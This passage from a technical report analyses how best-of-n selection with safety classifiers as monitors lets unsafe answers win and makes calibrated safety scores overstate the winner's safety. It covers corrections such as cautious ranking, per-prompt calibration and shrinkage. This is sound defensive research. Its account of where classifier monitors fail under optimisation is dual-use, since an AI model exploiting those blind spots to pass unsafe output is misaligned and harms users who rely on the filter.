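4. Return each survivor with probability max(0, (score − λ)/β)/m.

The setting β controls caution. For four survivors with quality scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Quality score | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 26% |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 24% |
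| 1 | 0% | 0% | 21% |

A small β gives ordinary ranking, and a large one gives nearly random selection. For any number of candidates, the probability of an unsafe choice is at most

κ + √(κ(1 − κ)R/β).

In the simulation, κ was 2.5%, R was 4 and β was 1, so the limit is 34%. The measured unsafe rate was far lower, between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n. A step in the proof gives a tighter limit when κ is small. No survivor can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under random selection, so the probability is also at most κ(1 + R/β), which is 12.5% here. The protection weakens as β gets smaller. At 8,192 candidates, the unsafe rate was 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02.

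The classifier's average error limits κ. An unsafe answer has a true safety of 0 in this analysis and needs a score of at least b to pass, so each false acceptance is an error of at least b. κ is therefore at most ε_g²/(b²q), where ε_g is the root-mean-square error of the safety score and q is the share of candidates that pass. In the simulation, this bound is 4.1%. If the average error is small and enough candidates pass, those that pass are mostly safe, and the cautious rule stops the ranking from undoing that.

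But the rule doesn't distinguish safe survivors from unsafe ones, so it also weakens a ranking that favours safe answers. With Skywork and 256 candidates, ordinary ranking made an unsafe choice 6.8% of the time and the cautious rule 8.7%. With Beaver, the cautious rule did better. An operator who doesn't know whether a quality model favours safe answers gets a guaranteed limit from the rule, but loses some safety if the model does favour them. Labelling the top-ranked survivors for a few hundred prompts would show whether it does.

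### One classifier as the judge of another

All the unsafe rates in the language-model experiment count answers that Llama Guard passed and HarmBench's classifier flagged. They measure disagreement between two classifiers, and either one could be wrong.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared HarmBench's classifier with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless answers, a false-alarm rate of 16%. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found a false-alarm rate of 26.8% on 300 examples, a third of which were harmless texts chosen to resemble harmful ones.

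Both false-alarm rates are higher than the 13.4% of chosen answers that the classifier flagged in the experiment. If the classifier had also flagged 16% of harmless answers there, a perfect filter would have appeared to do worse than Llama Guard did. The actual false-alarm rate must have been lower, perhaps because many of the answers that passed the filter were plain refusals, but false alarms could still make up much of the 13.4%.

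They could also distort the comparison between reward models. Beaver favours answers that engage with the request, and harmless answers of that kind are more likely than refusals to trigger false alarms. Some of the apparent increase in unsafe choices could therefore be harmless answers wrongly flagged as unsafe.

Missed harm would have the opposite effect, and HarmBench's classifier missed nearly half of the harmful answers in the test by Wan and colleagues. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, with human labels. Each judge was much less accurate than usual on answers that all the others had misjudged. If Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier tend to miss the same harmful answers, some of those answers passed both and aren't counted in the unsafe rates. The study's overall accuracy figures are close to chance, but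 they come from a hard sample of answers that another judge had already flagged, so they don't describe ordinary performance.

Wachi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate the chosen answers on a scale that penalises both harmful and useless ones. Its ratings fell as n grew, while Beaver's own scores rose. The two judges' agreement makes it less likely that HarmBench's classifier alone produced the pattern, but both could make the same errors. The experiment has no human labels for the chosen answers to settle the question.

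### Ranking by the safety score itself

The same bounds apply to ordinary best-of-n selection by safety score. Wachi and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their proof in three steps.

1. The proof uses only two facts about the procedure: the candidates are independent, and the system returns the survivor with the highest score. It makes no use of what the score measures.
2. Let every candidate pass the filter, and put the safety score S in place of the quality score. A(t) is then the probability that a candidate is safe and has S > t, and B(t) is the probability that it is unsafe and has S > t.
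3. Both bounds and the tail condition hold with these new meanings.

Keeping a safety threshold changes little if the system then picks the safest-scoring candidate. That candidate passes whenever any candidate does, so the threshold only matters when every candidate fails, in which case the system returns nothing.

An unsafe answer should be less likely to outscore every safe one on safety than on quality, because a safety classifier learns to score safe answers higher and a quality model may not. In the simulation, safe answers that passed the filter had a safety score of 0.95, and unsafe ones had 0.90. Ranking by safety would therefore have returned a safe answer whenever one passed the filter, while ranking by quality almost always returned an unsafe answer when there were 8,192 candidates.

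If safety scores are bell-shaped and unsafe answers' scores have the larger spread, the unsafe scores have the heavier upper tail, even if their average is much lower. With enough candidates, the highest-scoring answer will then almost always be unsafe, but this may take an unrealistic number. Suppose 99% of answers are safe, with scores averaging 1 and a spread of 0.2, and 1% are unsafe, with scores averaging 0 and a spread of 0.5. On average, the best unsafe score doesn't match the best safe one until there are more than a million candidates.

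Selection can also do harm when the tail condition fails, as in the earlier example of the misjudged top 1%, which included some safe answers. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case too. As n grows, the chance that the winner is safe approaches the share of safe answers at the very top of the score range, so an unsafe winner becomes almost certain only if that share falls to zero.

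## Is a well-calibrated classifier immune?

Smith and Winkler's theorem is about unbiased scores. Many safety classifiers instead output a probability, which should be calibrated, a different property from being unbiased. If the scores are calibrated for each prompt separately, choosing the candidate with the highest score doesn't overstate its safety. But researchers usually test calibration on average over many prompts, and scores that pass this weaker test can still overstate how safe the chosen candidate is.

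### Unbiased and calibrated scores

Checking whether a score is unbiased means averaging the scores of answers with the same true safety, while checking whether it is calibrated means averaging the true safety of answers with the same score.

In the earlier 100-point example, candidates averaged 60 and half the variance of the scores was error. The score was unbiased, but the highest-scoring of 16 candidates had an average score of 85 and an average true safety of only 72.5. A calibrated score would give an answer like this 72.5, matching its average true safety. But the calibrated score would be biased, because answers with a true safety of 80 would score only 70 on average.

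A score that makes errors can't have both properties:

1. If S is calibrated, S − T averages zero at every value of S, so S(S − T) averages zero.
2. If S is unbiased, S − T averages zero at every value of T, so T(S − T) averages zero.
3. Subtracting the second average from the first shows that (S − T)² averages zero, which is possible only if S always equals T.

When answers are either safe (T = 1) or unsafe (T = 0), an unbiased score would have to average 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones. Probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so only a perfect classifier's probabilities could meet this condition. Smith and Winkler's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the probabilities of an imperfect classifier, and we need a separate argument to determine whether selection makes them too high.

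### The Bayesian argument

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian estimate needs no adjustment for selection. It already takes account of all the data, including the data that determined the choice, so learning that someone chose the option because of those data adds no information.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a laboratory that tests several similar drugs and picks the one with the largest measured effect. True effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement has an error with variance σ². The best estimate of a drug's true effect, given a measured effect of x, is then x/(1 + σ²). This formula doesn't depend on the number of drugs tested or the other drugs' results.

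Senn simulated the case σ² = 4, where the estimate should be 0.2 times the measurement. The fitted multiplier was 0.19 for drugs picked at random and 0.20 for drugs with the highest measurement out of ten. The winners had higher measurements, but a winner and a random drug with the same measurement had the same expected effect.

The argument works because we assume the laboratory already knows the distribution of true effects. The other nine drugs are draws from that known distribution, so the laboratory can't learn anything about the tenth from their results.

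*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that answer questions with probabilities, proves a version of this for any selection rule. Let q be the probability reported for a candidate, and let I be the other information that determines whether the system returns it. If the candidate's true probability of being right, given q and I, is q, then it is still q after the system returns the candidate. The proof is about correct answers, but it works the same way for safe ones.

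### Independent candidates on one prompt

In best-of-n, the winner depends on every candidate's score, including the losing ones. A calibrated score stays calibrated for the winner if the losing scores add no information, beyond the winner's own score, about whether the winner is safe.

A classifier is immune when the candidates are independent answers to one prompt and its score is calibrated for that prompt. Suppose 95% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, and the classifier passes 90% of the safe answers and 10% of the unsafe ones. Then 85.5% of all answers are safe and pass, and 0.5% are unsafe and pass, so 99.4% of passing answers are safe. A passing answer picked from 16 is as likely to be safe as a single answer that passes.

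Calibration on each prompt also prevents extra candidates from lowering the winner's chance of being safe. That chance then equals, on average, the highest score, which can't fall when the system draws another candidate. In the earlier example of the misjudged top 1%, only 20% of the top-ranked answers were safe. A classifier calibrated for that prompt would have scored them at 20%, so they would rarely have won.

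This condition is hard to meet because it has to hold at the very top of the score range, where labelled examples are scarce. Meeting it also doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that gave every answer to this prompt a score of 95% would be perfectly calibrated, but best-of-n would then choose at random.

### Calibration averaged over prompts

Now suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The model's answers are safe 95% of the time on easy prompts but only 20% of the time on hard ones. The classifier still passes 90% of safe answers and 10% of unsafe ones on both kinds of prompt.

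Over all prompts, 57.5% of answers are safe. The rate is 92.4% among answers that pass and 13.1% among answers that fail. An operator who reports these two rates as the scores for a pass and a fail therefore has a perfectly calibrated score for random answers.

The table shows what happens when the system returns a random passing candidate, or a random failing one if none passes.

| Candidates (n) | Safe share of all returned answers | Safe share of returned answers that passed |
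|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 87.0% |
| 16 | 84.1% | 84.4% |

Selection raises the share of returned answers that are safe from 57.5% to about 84%. But the reported score for a passing winner is still 92.4%, which is now about 8 points too high.

An answer that passes has a 99.4% chance of being safe if the prompt is easy and a 69.2% chance if it is hard, however many candidates the system draws. But with more candidates, a larger share of the passing winners come from hard prompts. When the system draws one answer per prompt, 23% of those that pass are from hard prompts, because answers to hard prompts usually fail. With 16 candidates, almost every hard prompt produces at least one pass, so the share rises to about half.

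Another way to see this is to follow one passing answer among 16 candidates. It has a 7% chance of being returned on an easy prompt, where many other candidates also pass, and a 24% chance on a hard prompt, where few do. Being returned is therefore evidence that the prompt is hard, which makes the answer less likely to be safe.

### What the losing scores reveal

The same reasoning applies to a common-value auction. The losing estimates contain information about the value of what the winner bought, just as the losing scores in best-of-n contain information about how hard the prompt is.

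In the two-prompt example, about 14 of 16 candidates pass on an easy prompt and about 4 of 16 on a hard one, so counting the passes usually distinguishes the two prompts.

| Candidates that pass, out of 16 | Chance that a passing winner is safe |
|---|---|
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 70% |
| 9 | 78% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 14 | 99% |

These probabilities use all the evidence, so by Dawid's argument they remain correct after selection. The operator has an advantage over an oil company because it can see every score, while the oil company has to shade its bid without seeing its rivals' estimates.

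Senn finds the same effect by changing one assumption about the drugs. Suppose they belong to one chemical class, and the laboratory doesn't know how effective the class is on average. It can then use the results for the other drugs to help estimate that average. Let half the variance in true effects be between classes, let σ² be 0.5, and let the best of 16 drugs have a measured effect of 3. By Senn's formula, the best estimate of its true effect is 2.42 if the others average 2, and 1.58 if they average 0. Without information about the others, it would be 2.

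So the other results can raise or lower the estimate. They lower it on average for a winner, because a drug with a given measurement is more likely to rank first if its class is weak. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) describes this kind of model as a way to partly restore the non-Bayesian intuition that selection matters.

### The StartLux-Decision study

Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect in language models that verify answers by giving each one a probability of being correct. Their best-of-n tests used arithmetic and reasoning problems, so they tested correctness, not safety.

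When a 9-billion-parameter verifier gave single answers a confidence of 80–90%, 92% of them were right. When it gave the same confidence to the highest-scoring of 32 answers, that answer was right only 78% of the time. The verifier was slightly underconfident about single answers and slightly overconfident about the highest-scoring ones.

Verifiers calibrated on single answers were overconfident about the best-of-16 winners in 111 of 113 combinations of a verifier and an answer-writing model. The overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

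To explain this, the paper proves a proposition about problems that differ in how easy they are. It assumes that the candidates for each problem are independent, that no scores tie, and that two further conditions hold:

- Among answers with the same score, those to easier problems are at least as likely to be correct.
- Easier problems tend to get higher scores. More exactly, the chance that an answer scores below any given level never increases as problems get easier.

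Under these assumptions, winners with a given score can't become more accurate as n grows. So a score that is calibrated for single answers is either right or too high for winners.

The proof concerns which problems the winners with a score of s come from. An answer with that score remains the winner after the system draws one more candidate only if the new candidate scores below s. This is less likely on an easy problem, so with each extra candidate, a larger share of these winners comes from hard problems, where an answer with the same score is less likely to be correct.

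To check the first condition, Zhuang and colleagues estimated how easy each problem was from the average score of the competing answers. Answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right 75.6% of the time in the hardest third by this measure, 93.4% in the middle third and 98.3% in the easiest third. They note that this fits the condition but doesn't prove it, since the competing scores are only a stand-in for how easy a problem is.

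With safety classifiers, the second condition might fail. Suppose a classifier reacts to violent words and has no category for misinformation. Of the answers to weapons requests, 90% are safe, but only half pass. Of the answers to fake-news requests, 50% are safe, but 90% pass. If the two kinds of request are equally common, and passing is unrelated to safety within each kind, a random passing answer is safe 64% of the time. If the highest-scoring of 16 answers passes, it is safe 70% of the time, so a calibrated score of 64% understates its safety. The proposition gives a good reason to expect overstatement, but an operator would have to check whether the prompts whose answers score higher are also the ones whose answers are safer.

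### Correcting the winner's probability

Zhuang and colleagues' correction uses the losing scores much as the two-prompt example uses the count of passes. For best-of-n, it has three steps.

1. Run the selection on problems with known answers, and record whether each winner is correct.
2. Fit a logistic model that predicts this from the winner's reported confidence, the average score of the candidates, n and ln n.
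3. Adjust the model's predictions with a curve that never falls (isotonic regression), so that they match the observed accuracy.

The model uses the average score to estimate how hard the problem is, and the two terms for n to account for how strong the selection was. These inputs are the same for every candidate in a set, so the correction changes the probability the operator reports but not which answer the user gets.

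In tests with five verifiers and 2 to 32 candidates, ordinary calibration left the winners' confidence between 0.8 and 14.6 points too high. After the correction, it was between 1.2 points too low and 0.3 points too high. The team had fitted the correction only with 1, 4 and 16 candidates, but it also worked for numbers in between and up to 32.

The corrections worked less well on unfamiliar problems. When the team fitted them on one set of data and applied them to new datasets, winners were still overconfident by up to 6.1 points. This matters for safety because attackers keep inventing new kinds of prompt. An operator would also need labels for a sample of winners, and new labels after changing n or the language model. Calibrated probabilities don't by themselves guarantee a limit on the error rate, although labelled winners can also be used to provide that guarantee.

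### How calibration varies between prompts

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group a classifier's verdicts by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of zero means perfect calibration by this measure. None of the following studies tests calibration on the safest-scoring answer picked from many answers to one prompt, but they show how much calibration differs between collections of prompts.

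In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found that nine guard models tended to be overconfident. All nine had an average error above 10% when judging answers. The error also depended on which language model wrote the answers. For Llama Guard 3, it ranged from 17.1% to 36.5% across ten models, so a classifier calibrated for one model's answers may be badly calibrated for another's.

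*Safety Reconstructed* tested 13 newer and older guards on seven collections in 2026. The table gives the calibration error of four of them. The first three collections contain chatbot answers, and PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| Classifier | XSTest-Response | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% | 7.5% |
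| WildGuard 7B | 2.1% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.2% | 11.4% | 12.0% | 23.5% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 1.9% | 4.8% | 14.2% | 15.1% |

LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own classifier, had the lowest average error of the 13, at 8.8%, but its error was eight times as large on PHTest as on XSTest-Response. A single average would be misleading for any of these classifiers.

The choice of prompts can also change the measured error within one dataset. For Llama Guard 3 on SafeRLHF, the error was 25.3% in the 2024 study and 7.4% in *Safety Reconstructed*, which kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer. That selection may explain much of the difference.

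To be calibrated on both easy and hard prompts, a classifier that makes mistakes has to take the prompt into account. In the two-prompt example, a pass should mean a 99.4% chance that the answer is safe on one prompt and a 69.2% chance on the other. Some guards do react strongly to the prompt. When *Safety Reconstructed* moved the same safe answers from safe prompts to unsafe ones, the probability of "unsafe" rose by 39 points for Qwen3Guard and 21 points for Llama Guard 3, but by less than 1 point for ShieldGemma. The paper treats a large rise as a fault, which is right when the answer is clearly safe. For a borderline answer, though, calibration requires a somewhat lower safety score on a dangerous prompt.

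### Why an overall correction is not enough

A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every verdict by one constant, the temperature. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on six general-purpose language models used as moderators. All six were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Gemma-2-9B's was 6.2, which turns a confidence of 99% into 68%. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

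Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same answer as before. Temperature scaling also uses one constant for all prompts, so it corrects only the average error. In the two-prompt example the average error is already zero, so it would have nothing to correct.

Some scores allow little correction of this kind. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. Rescaling with a single temperature reduced the label-only guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, so in best-of-n many candidates would often tie for the top score.

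### Calibration by verdict

Best-of-n usually returns an answer that the classifier has labelled safe, so an operator needs to know how often its safe verdicts are correct. The operator can calculate this from Hu's false-alarm and miss rates for four dedicated guards, which cover six collections, each with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

| Classifier | "Safe" verdicts that are right | "Unsafe" verdicts that are right |
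|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73% | 93% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 66% | 93% |
| WildGuard 7B | 89% | 87% |
| Aegis 7B | 83% | 82% |

Most of the items are prompts or statements rather than chatbot answers. WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlaps with one of the collections, and the shares would change with the proportion of harmful items. Still, for two of the four guards, a safe verdict was much less trustworthy than an unsafe one.

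Hu also reports calibration error separately for truly harmful and truly harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that flagged 85% of harmless content, had an error of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. This split is less informative about calibration than it looks, because grouping by the true label is close to testing whether a score is unbiased, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier fails that test if it makes mistakes. In the two-prompt example, every unsafe answer that passes has a score of 92.4%, and every one of those passes is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's 37% error over all items is better evidence that it is badly calibrated.

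*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) shows why one calibration curve can't be accurate for both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts if they are right at different rates. Suppose that at some confidence level, three quarters of the verdicts are "safe" and right 80% of the time, and the rest are "unsafe" and right 96% of the time. A curve fitted to all of them would report 84%, which is 4 points too high for the safe verdicts and 12 points too low for the unsafe ones.

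They also trained small models, called probes, to estimate from a classifier's internal state whether its verdict was wrong, and reversed those that were probably wrong. GPT-5-Nano provided the correct labels by applying a written policy. In all 60 comparisons, using a separate probe for each type of verdict gave better agreement with the policy than using one shared probe. Adding separate calibration curves to the separate probes made almost no further difference.

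A system's average calibration error can stay almost the same even when the system catches many more unsafe answers. On SafeRLHF, the system with one shared probe and curve caught 24% of the unsafe answers that WildGuard had missed, with a calibration error of 1.5%. With separate probes and curves, it caught 38%, with an error of 1.4%.

Probes given only the classifier's score caught between 10 and 48 percentage points fewer of the unsafe answers the classifier missed than probes given its internal state. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier tends to rate these missed answers as safe with high confidence, so the score gives little sign of the error. These are the unsafe answers that best-of-n is most likely to return, and recalibrating the score can't separate them from safe answers with the same score.

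## Does shrinking the scores correct the overstatement?

Smith and Winkler proposed shrinkage as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. It pulls each score towards an average, more strongly the less reliable the score is. In the normal model, this removes the overstatement completely if the operator knows how reliable the scores are. Shrinkage changes which candidate wins only if some candidates' scores are more reliable than others. The hard part is measuring the size of the classifier's error, which the operator can't do from the scores alone.

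### The shrinkage formula

Suppose true safety and errors follow bell curves and the score is unbiased. Let μ be the candidates' average true safety. Before we see a candidate's score, our best estimate of its true safety is μ, with error variance τ². The score S is another estimate of its true safety, with error variance σ². We can find the best combination of these two estimates in three steps.

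1. Weight each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, so that the more accurate one counts for more.
2. This gives (μ/τ² + S/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²).
3. Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²σ² turns it into μ + w(S − μ), where w is the reliability τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With τ = σ = 1, w is one half. The highest score among 16 candidates is 2.50 above average, and shrinkage reduces this gain to 1.25, which is the top-scoring candidate's gain in true safety.

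The average correction grows with n at the same rate as the overstatement, even though the formula doesn't contain n. This is because shrinkage takes more off higher scores, and the winners of larger sets have higher scores. An operator who knows μ and w doesn't need to correct further for selection, for the reason Dawid gave.

If w is the same for every candidate, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the same answer wins. But it can change whether that answer is released. In the earlier 100-point example, the winner's score shrinks from 85 to 72.5, so an operator who releases only answers above 75 would now withhold it.

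### When reliability differs between candidates

A classifier may score ordinary prose accurately but make large errors on poetry or code. Suppose τ = 1 and μ = 0, and one answer scores 3 with an error spread of 2, while another scores 2 with an error spread of 0.5.

| | Score | σ | w | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A has the higher raw score, but B scores higher after shrinking. A's raw score is weak evidence that it is safe, because a classifier this noisy often gives an average answer a 3.

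This removes the advantage that noisily scored texts have in best-of-n. If the system repeatedly chooses between one answer of each kind, choosing by raw score gains 0.32 in true safety over a random pick. Choosing by shrunk score gains 0.40, and a perfect judge would gain 0.56.

### Empirical Bayes

The operator rarely knows μ and τ in advance. Empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the same scores they then shrink. If the operator knows σ, they can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the scores.

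In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinking three or more independent, normally distributed estimates towards a common point can lower their total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. This applies to the total error, not to each estimate, so shrinkage can still make the winner's estimate worse. *The projack*, a paper on ranking in genomics, notes that most of the literature on shrinkage methods assumes independent estimates. Scores from one classifier may not be independent.

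The shrinkage formula also assumes that true values follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in 2011, drops this assumption. If errors are normal with spread σ, the average true value behind a score S is

S + σ² · (d/dS) ln p(S),

where p is the density of the scores. Above the most common scores, p falls as S rises, so the added term is negative and the estimate is below the score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is μ + w(S − μ) again.

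Geneticists use this formula because they measure the effects of many genetic variants and look most closely at those with the largest measured effects. As *SumVg* explains, these variants may stand out partly because random errors exaggerated their effects. The method described in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* divides the range of measured effects into bins of equal width, estimates p from the bins and corrects each effect. It needs no assumption about how the true effects are distributed.

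Tweedie's formula still requires normal errors, and it fails badly without them. If σ = 1 and the density of large scores falls like 1/x⁴, the formula lowers a score of 100 by only 0.04, because under normal errors a tail that heavy must come from a few truly exceptional candidates. If classifier errors caused the heavy tail instead, as in the earlier power-law example, a score of 100 would be almost no evidence of safety.

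### The scores don't reveal their own errors

In genetics, σ can be calculated from the number of people in the study. The size of a classifier's persistent error isn't known in this way, and the variance of the scores gives only the sum τ² + σ².

Suppose four candidates score 90, 70, 65 and 55, with an average of 70 and a variance of about 217. The estimate for the winner then depends entirely on the σ the operator assumes.

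| Assumed σ | Estimated τ² | w | Winner's shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 217 | 1 | 90 |
| 5 | 192 | 0.88 | 88 |
| 10 | 117 | 0.54 | 81 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

With σ = 15, errors alone would produce more variation than the scores have, so the estimate of τ² is zero and every candidate's adjusted score is the average.

Scoring the same text again doesn't measure all of the scorer's error. A classifier without random sampling would return 90, 70, 65 and 55 every time, so the operator would estimate σ as 0 and conclude that no correction is necessary. With a noisy judge, repetition measures only the occasion noise, which is the error that changes from one scoring to the next. If the true error variance is 100 and 80 of that is persistent, the operator would estimate σ² as 20 and report 88 for the winner when the correct figure is 81.

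Adding other judges doesn't solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all judges cannot be identified from their scores, however many judges there are. The scores stay the same if we add any pattern of differences between answers that averages zero to the answers' true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. For example, the scores would be identical whether refusals are safer than other answers or every judge overrates refusals.

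The operator therefore needs labels from a trusted judge. To estimate w, the operator can have the judge label two random answers to each of many prompts, then measure how much the difference in true safety rises for each extra point of difference in score. Comparing answers to the same prompt, as Afrin and Shihab also do, removes any error the answers share. With τ = σ = 1, 100 pairs would give an estimate of 0.50 for w, with a standard error of 0.05. The corrected gain for the best of 16 would then be 1.25, with a standard error of about 0.13.

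Random mistakes in the labels make this slope less precise but don't bias it. A more obvious method subtracts each label from the score and treats the variance of the differences as σ², but random mistakes in the labels inflate that estimate. Afrin and Shihab show that this method can't distinguish label noise from an error shared by all the judges. With τ = σ = 1 and a label noise variance of 0.5, the operator would estimate σ² as 1.5 and w as 0.25. The reported gain of 2.50 would shrink to 0.63, half of what it should be.

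Guaranteeing an upper limit on the error variance takes many more labels than estimating the variance. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit that holds for any errors within a fixed range and tried it on the GSM8K maths problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling uncertainty was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. They calculated that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

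### Which average to shrink towards

An operator could shrink each score towards an average pooled over all prompts or towards the average for its own prompt. The pooled average is easier to estimate, but shrinking towards it fails to account for differences between prompts, as does calibrating a classifier only over all prompts together.

Suppose easy and hard prompts are equally common, true safety averages 2 on easy prompts and −2 on hard ones, and τ = σ = 1 within each prompt. Across all prompts, true safety has a variance of 5, so w seems to be 5/6. The table gives averages for the best-scoring of 16 candidates.

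| | Score | True safety | Shrunk towards pooled average | Shrunk towards prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Hard prompt | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.42 | −0.75 |

Pooled shrinkage corrects too little on both kinds of prompt, because the large differences between prompts inflate its estimate of how reliable the scores are. The remaining overstatement is larger on hard prompts, where it matters most to an operator.

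The prompt's own average is imprecise when there are only a few candidates. In this example its standard error is 0.35 with 16 candidates and 0.71 with four. A hierarchical model, the kind of analysis that Smith and Winkler used, would also shrink the prompt's average towards the pooled one, more strongly when there are fewer candidates. More seriously, the prompt's average may itself be wrong. If a classifier scores all answers to fake-news requests 20 points too high, shrinking those scores towards their own average leaves the whole error in place, and it can be detected only with labels for that kind of request.

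Shrinkage is also likely to give erratic and even misleading results when the candidates fall into groups whose averages differ significantly, as Zhao, Lee and Barnes warn in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings* (2010).

Safety scores could easily have this problem. Suppose an attack produces 15 harmful answers with a true safety of 10 and one refusal with a true safety of 95, and σ is 20. The average is about 15 and w is 0.51, so a score of 95 for the refusal shrinks to 56. But a harmful answer would need an error of more than four standard deviations to score 95, so the high-scoring answer is almost certainly the refusal. The operator might therefore withhold the one good answer because the others were bad. A model with separate groups for refusals and harmful answers would avoid this mistake, but the operator would need labels to fit it.

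### Corrections compared in simulated experiments

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compare shrinkage with other corrections for companies that test several versions of something, such as a web page, and adopt the one with the best result. They separate three quantities:

- the winner's estimate minus its own true value, which is the overstatement;
- the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option;
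- regret, which is the true value of the best option minus that of the winner.

The overstatement is the sum of the other two quantities, as in Smith and Winkler's corrected example. A correction that keeps the candidates in the same order can reduce the overstatement but not the regret, because the same candidate is still chosen.

The main simulations compared two versions, with 20 to 100 participants in total, a true difference of zero to one standard deviation, and 20,000 runs for each setting. None of the corrections was best in every setting. When the versions were equally good, the least biased method was cross-fitting, which uses half the data to choose a winner and the other half to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When the difference was 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate did best, because the better version usually won and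 there was little overstatement to remove.

Berman and colleagues also simulated tests like those on Optimizely, a commercial platform for such experiments. Each test divided 5,700 visitors among two to ten versions, and 82% of the versions had no effect. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions. With more versions, bootstrap corrections, which repeat the selection on resampled data to estimate how much the winner is overstated, had lower error. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few versions, and shrinkage became more competitive as the number grew. Choosing by the uncorrected results gave the lowest regret for every number of versions.

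They identify two limits of shrinkage. With few options, the estimate of τ² is noisy, and when one option is far better than the rest, shrinkage can make its estimate too low. Their formula for two options shows both limits when each measured result has a standard error of 1. If the measured difference is 1, the estimate of τ² is zero, and shrinkage gives both options the same value even if the difference is real. If the true and measured differences are both 3, the better option is 1.5 above the average of the two, but shrinkage puts it only 1.17 above.

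These simulations are a favourable test for shrinkage because the data from an experiment with randomly assigned visitors show how large the random errors are. A safety classifier's scores don't include that information.

### Uncertainty about single answers

To account for differences in reliability between answers, an operator needs an estimate of σ for each one. Several research groups have built reward models that output an uncertainty estimate with each score. Most of these methods subtract a penalty from uncertain scores instead of shrinking them, which affects low scores differently. The table compares the two approaches with μ = 0, τ = 1 and a penalty equal to σ.

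| Score | σ | Shrunk score | Score minus σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

Both methods rank the reliable 2 above the unreliable 3, but they order the two answers that score −1 differently. Shrinkage ranks the uncertain one higher because its low score may be an error, while the penalty favors the one that is more certainly mediocre. Shrinkage gives the highest safety on average, but a penalty may suit an operator who mainly wants to avoid a rare catastrophic answer.

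Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimate uncertainty from the reward model's weights. After ordinary training, they use the Laplace approximation to estimate how much some of the weights could change while still fitting the training data. If those changes would alter an answer's reward a lot, its score is uncertain. To get the final score, they subtract k times the reward's standard deviation or variance from the reward, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

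They tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter one, drawing 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the larger model's ratings of the winners eventually fell as n grew, and the penalty considerably reduced this decline. But the larger model supplied both the training labels and the final ratings, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes in the labels. A classifier can be confidently wrong about a type of harm that its training data consistently label as safe.

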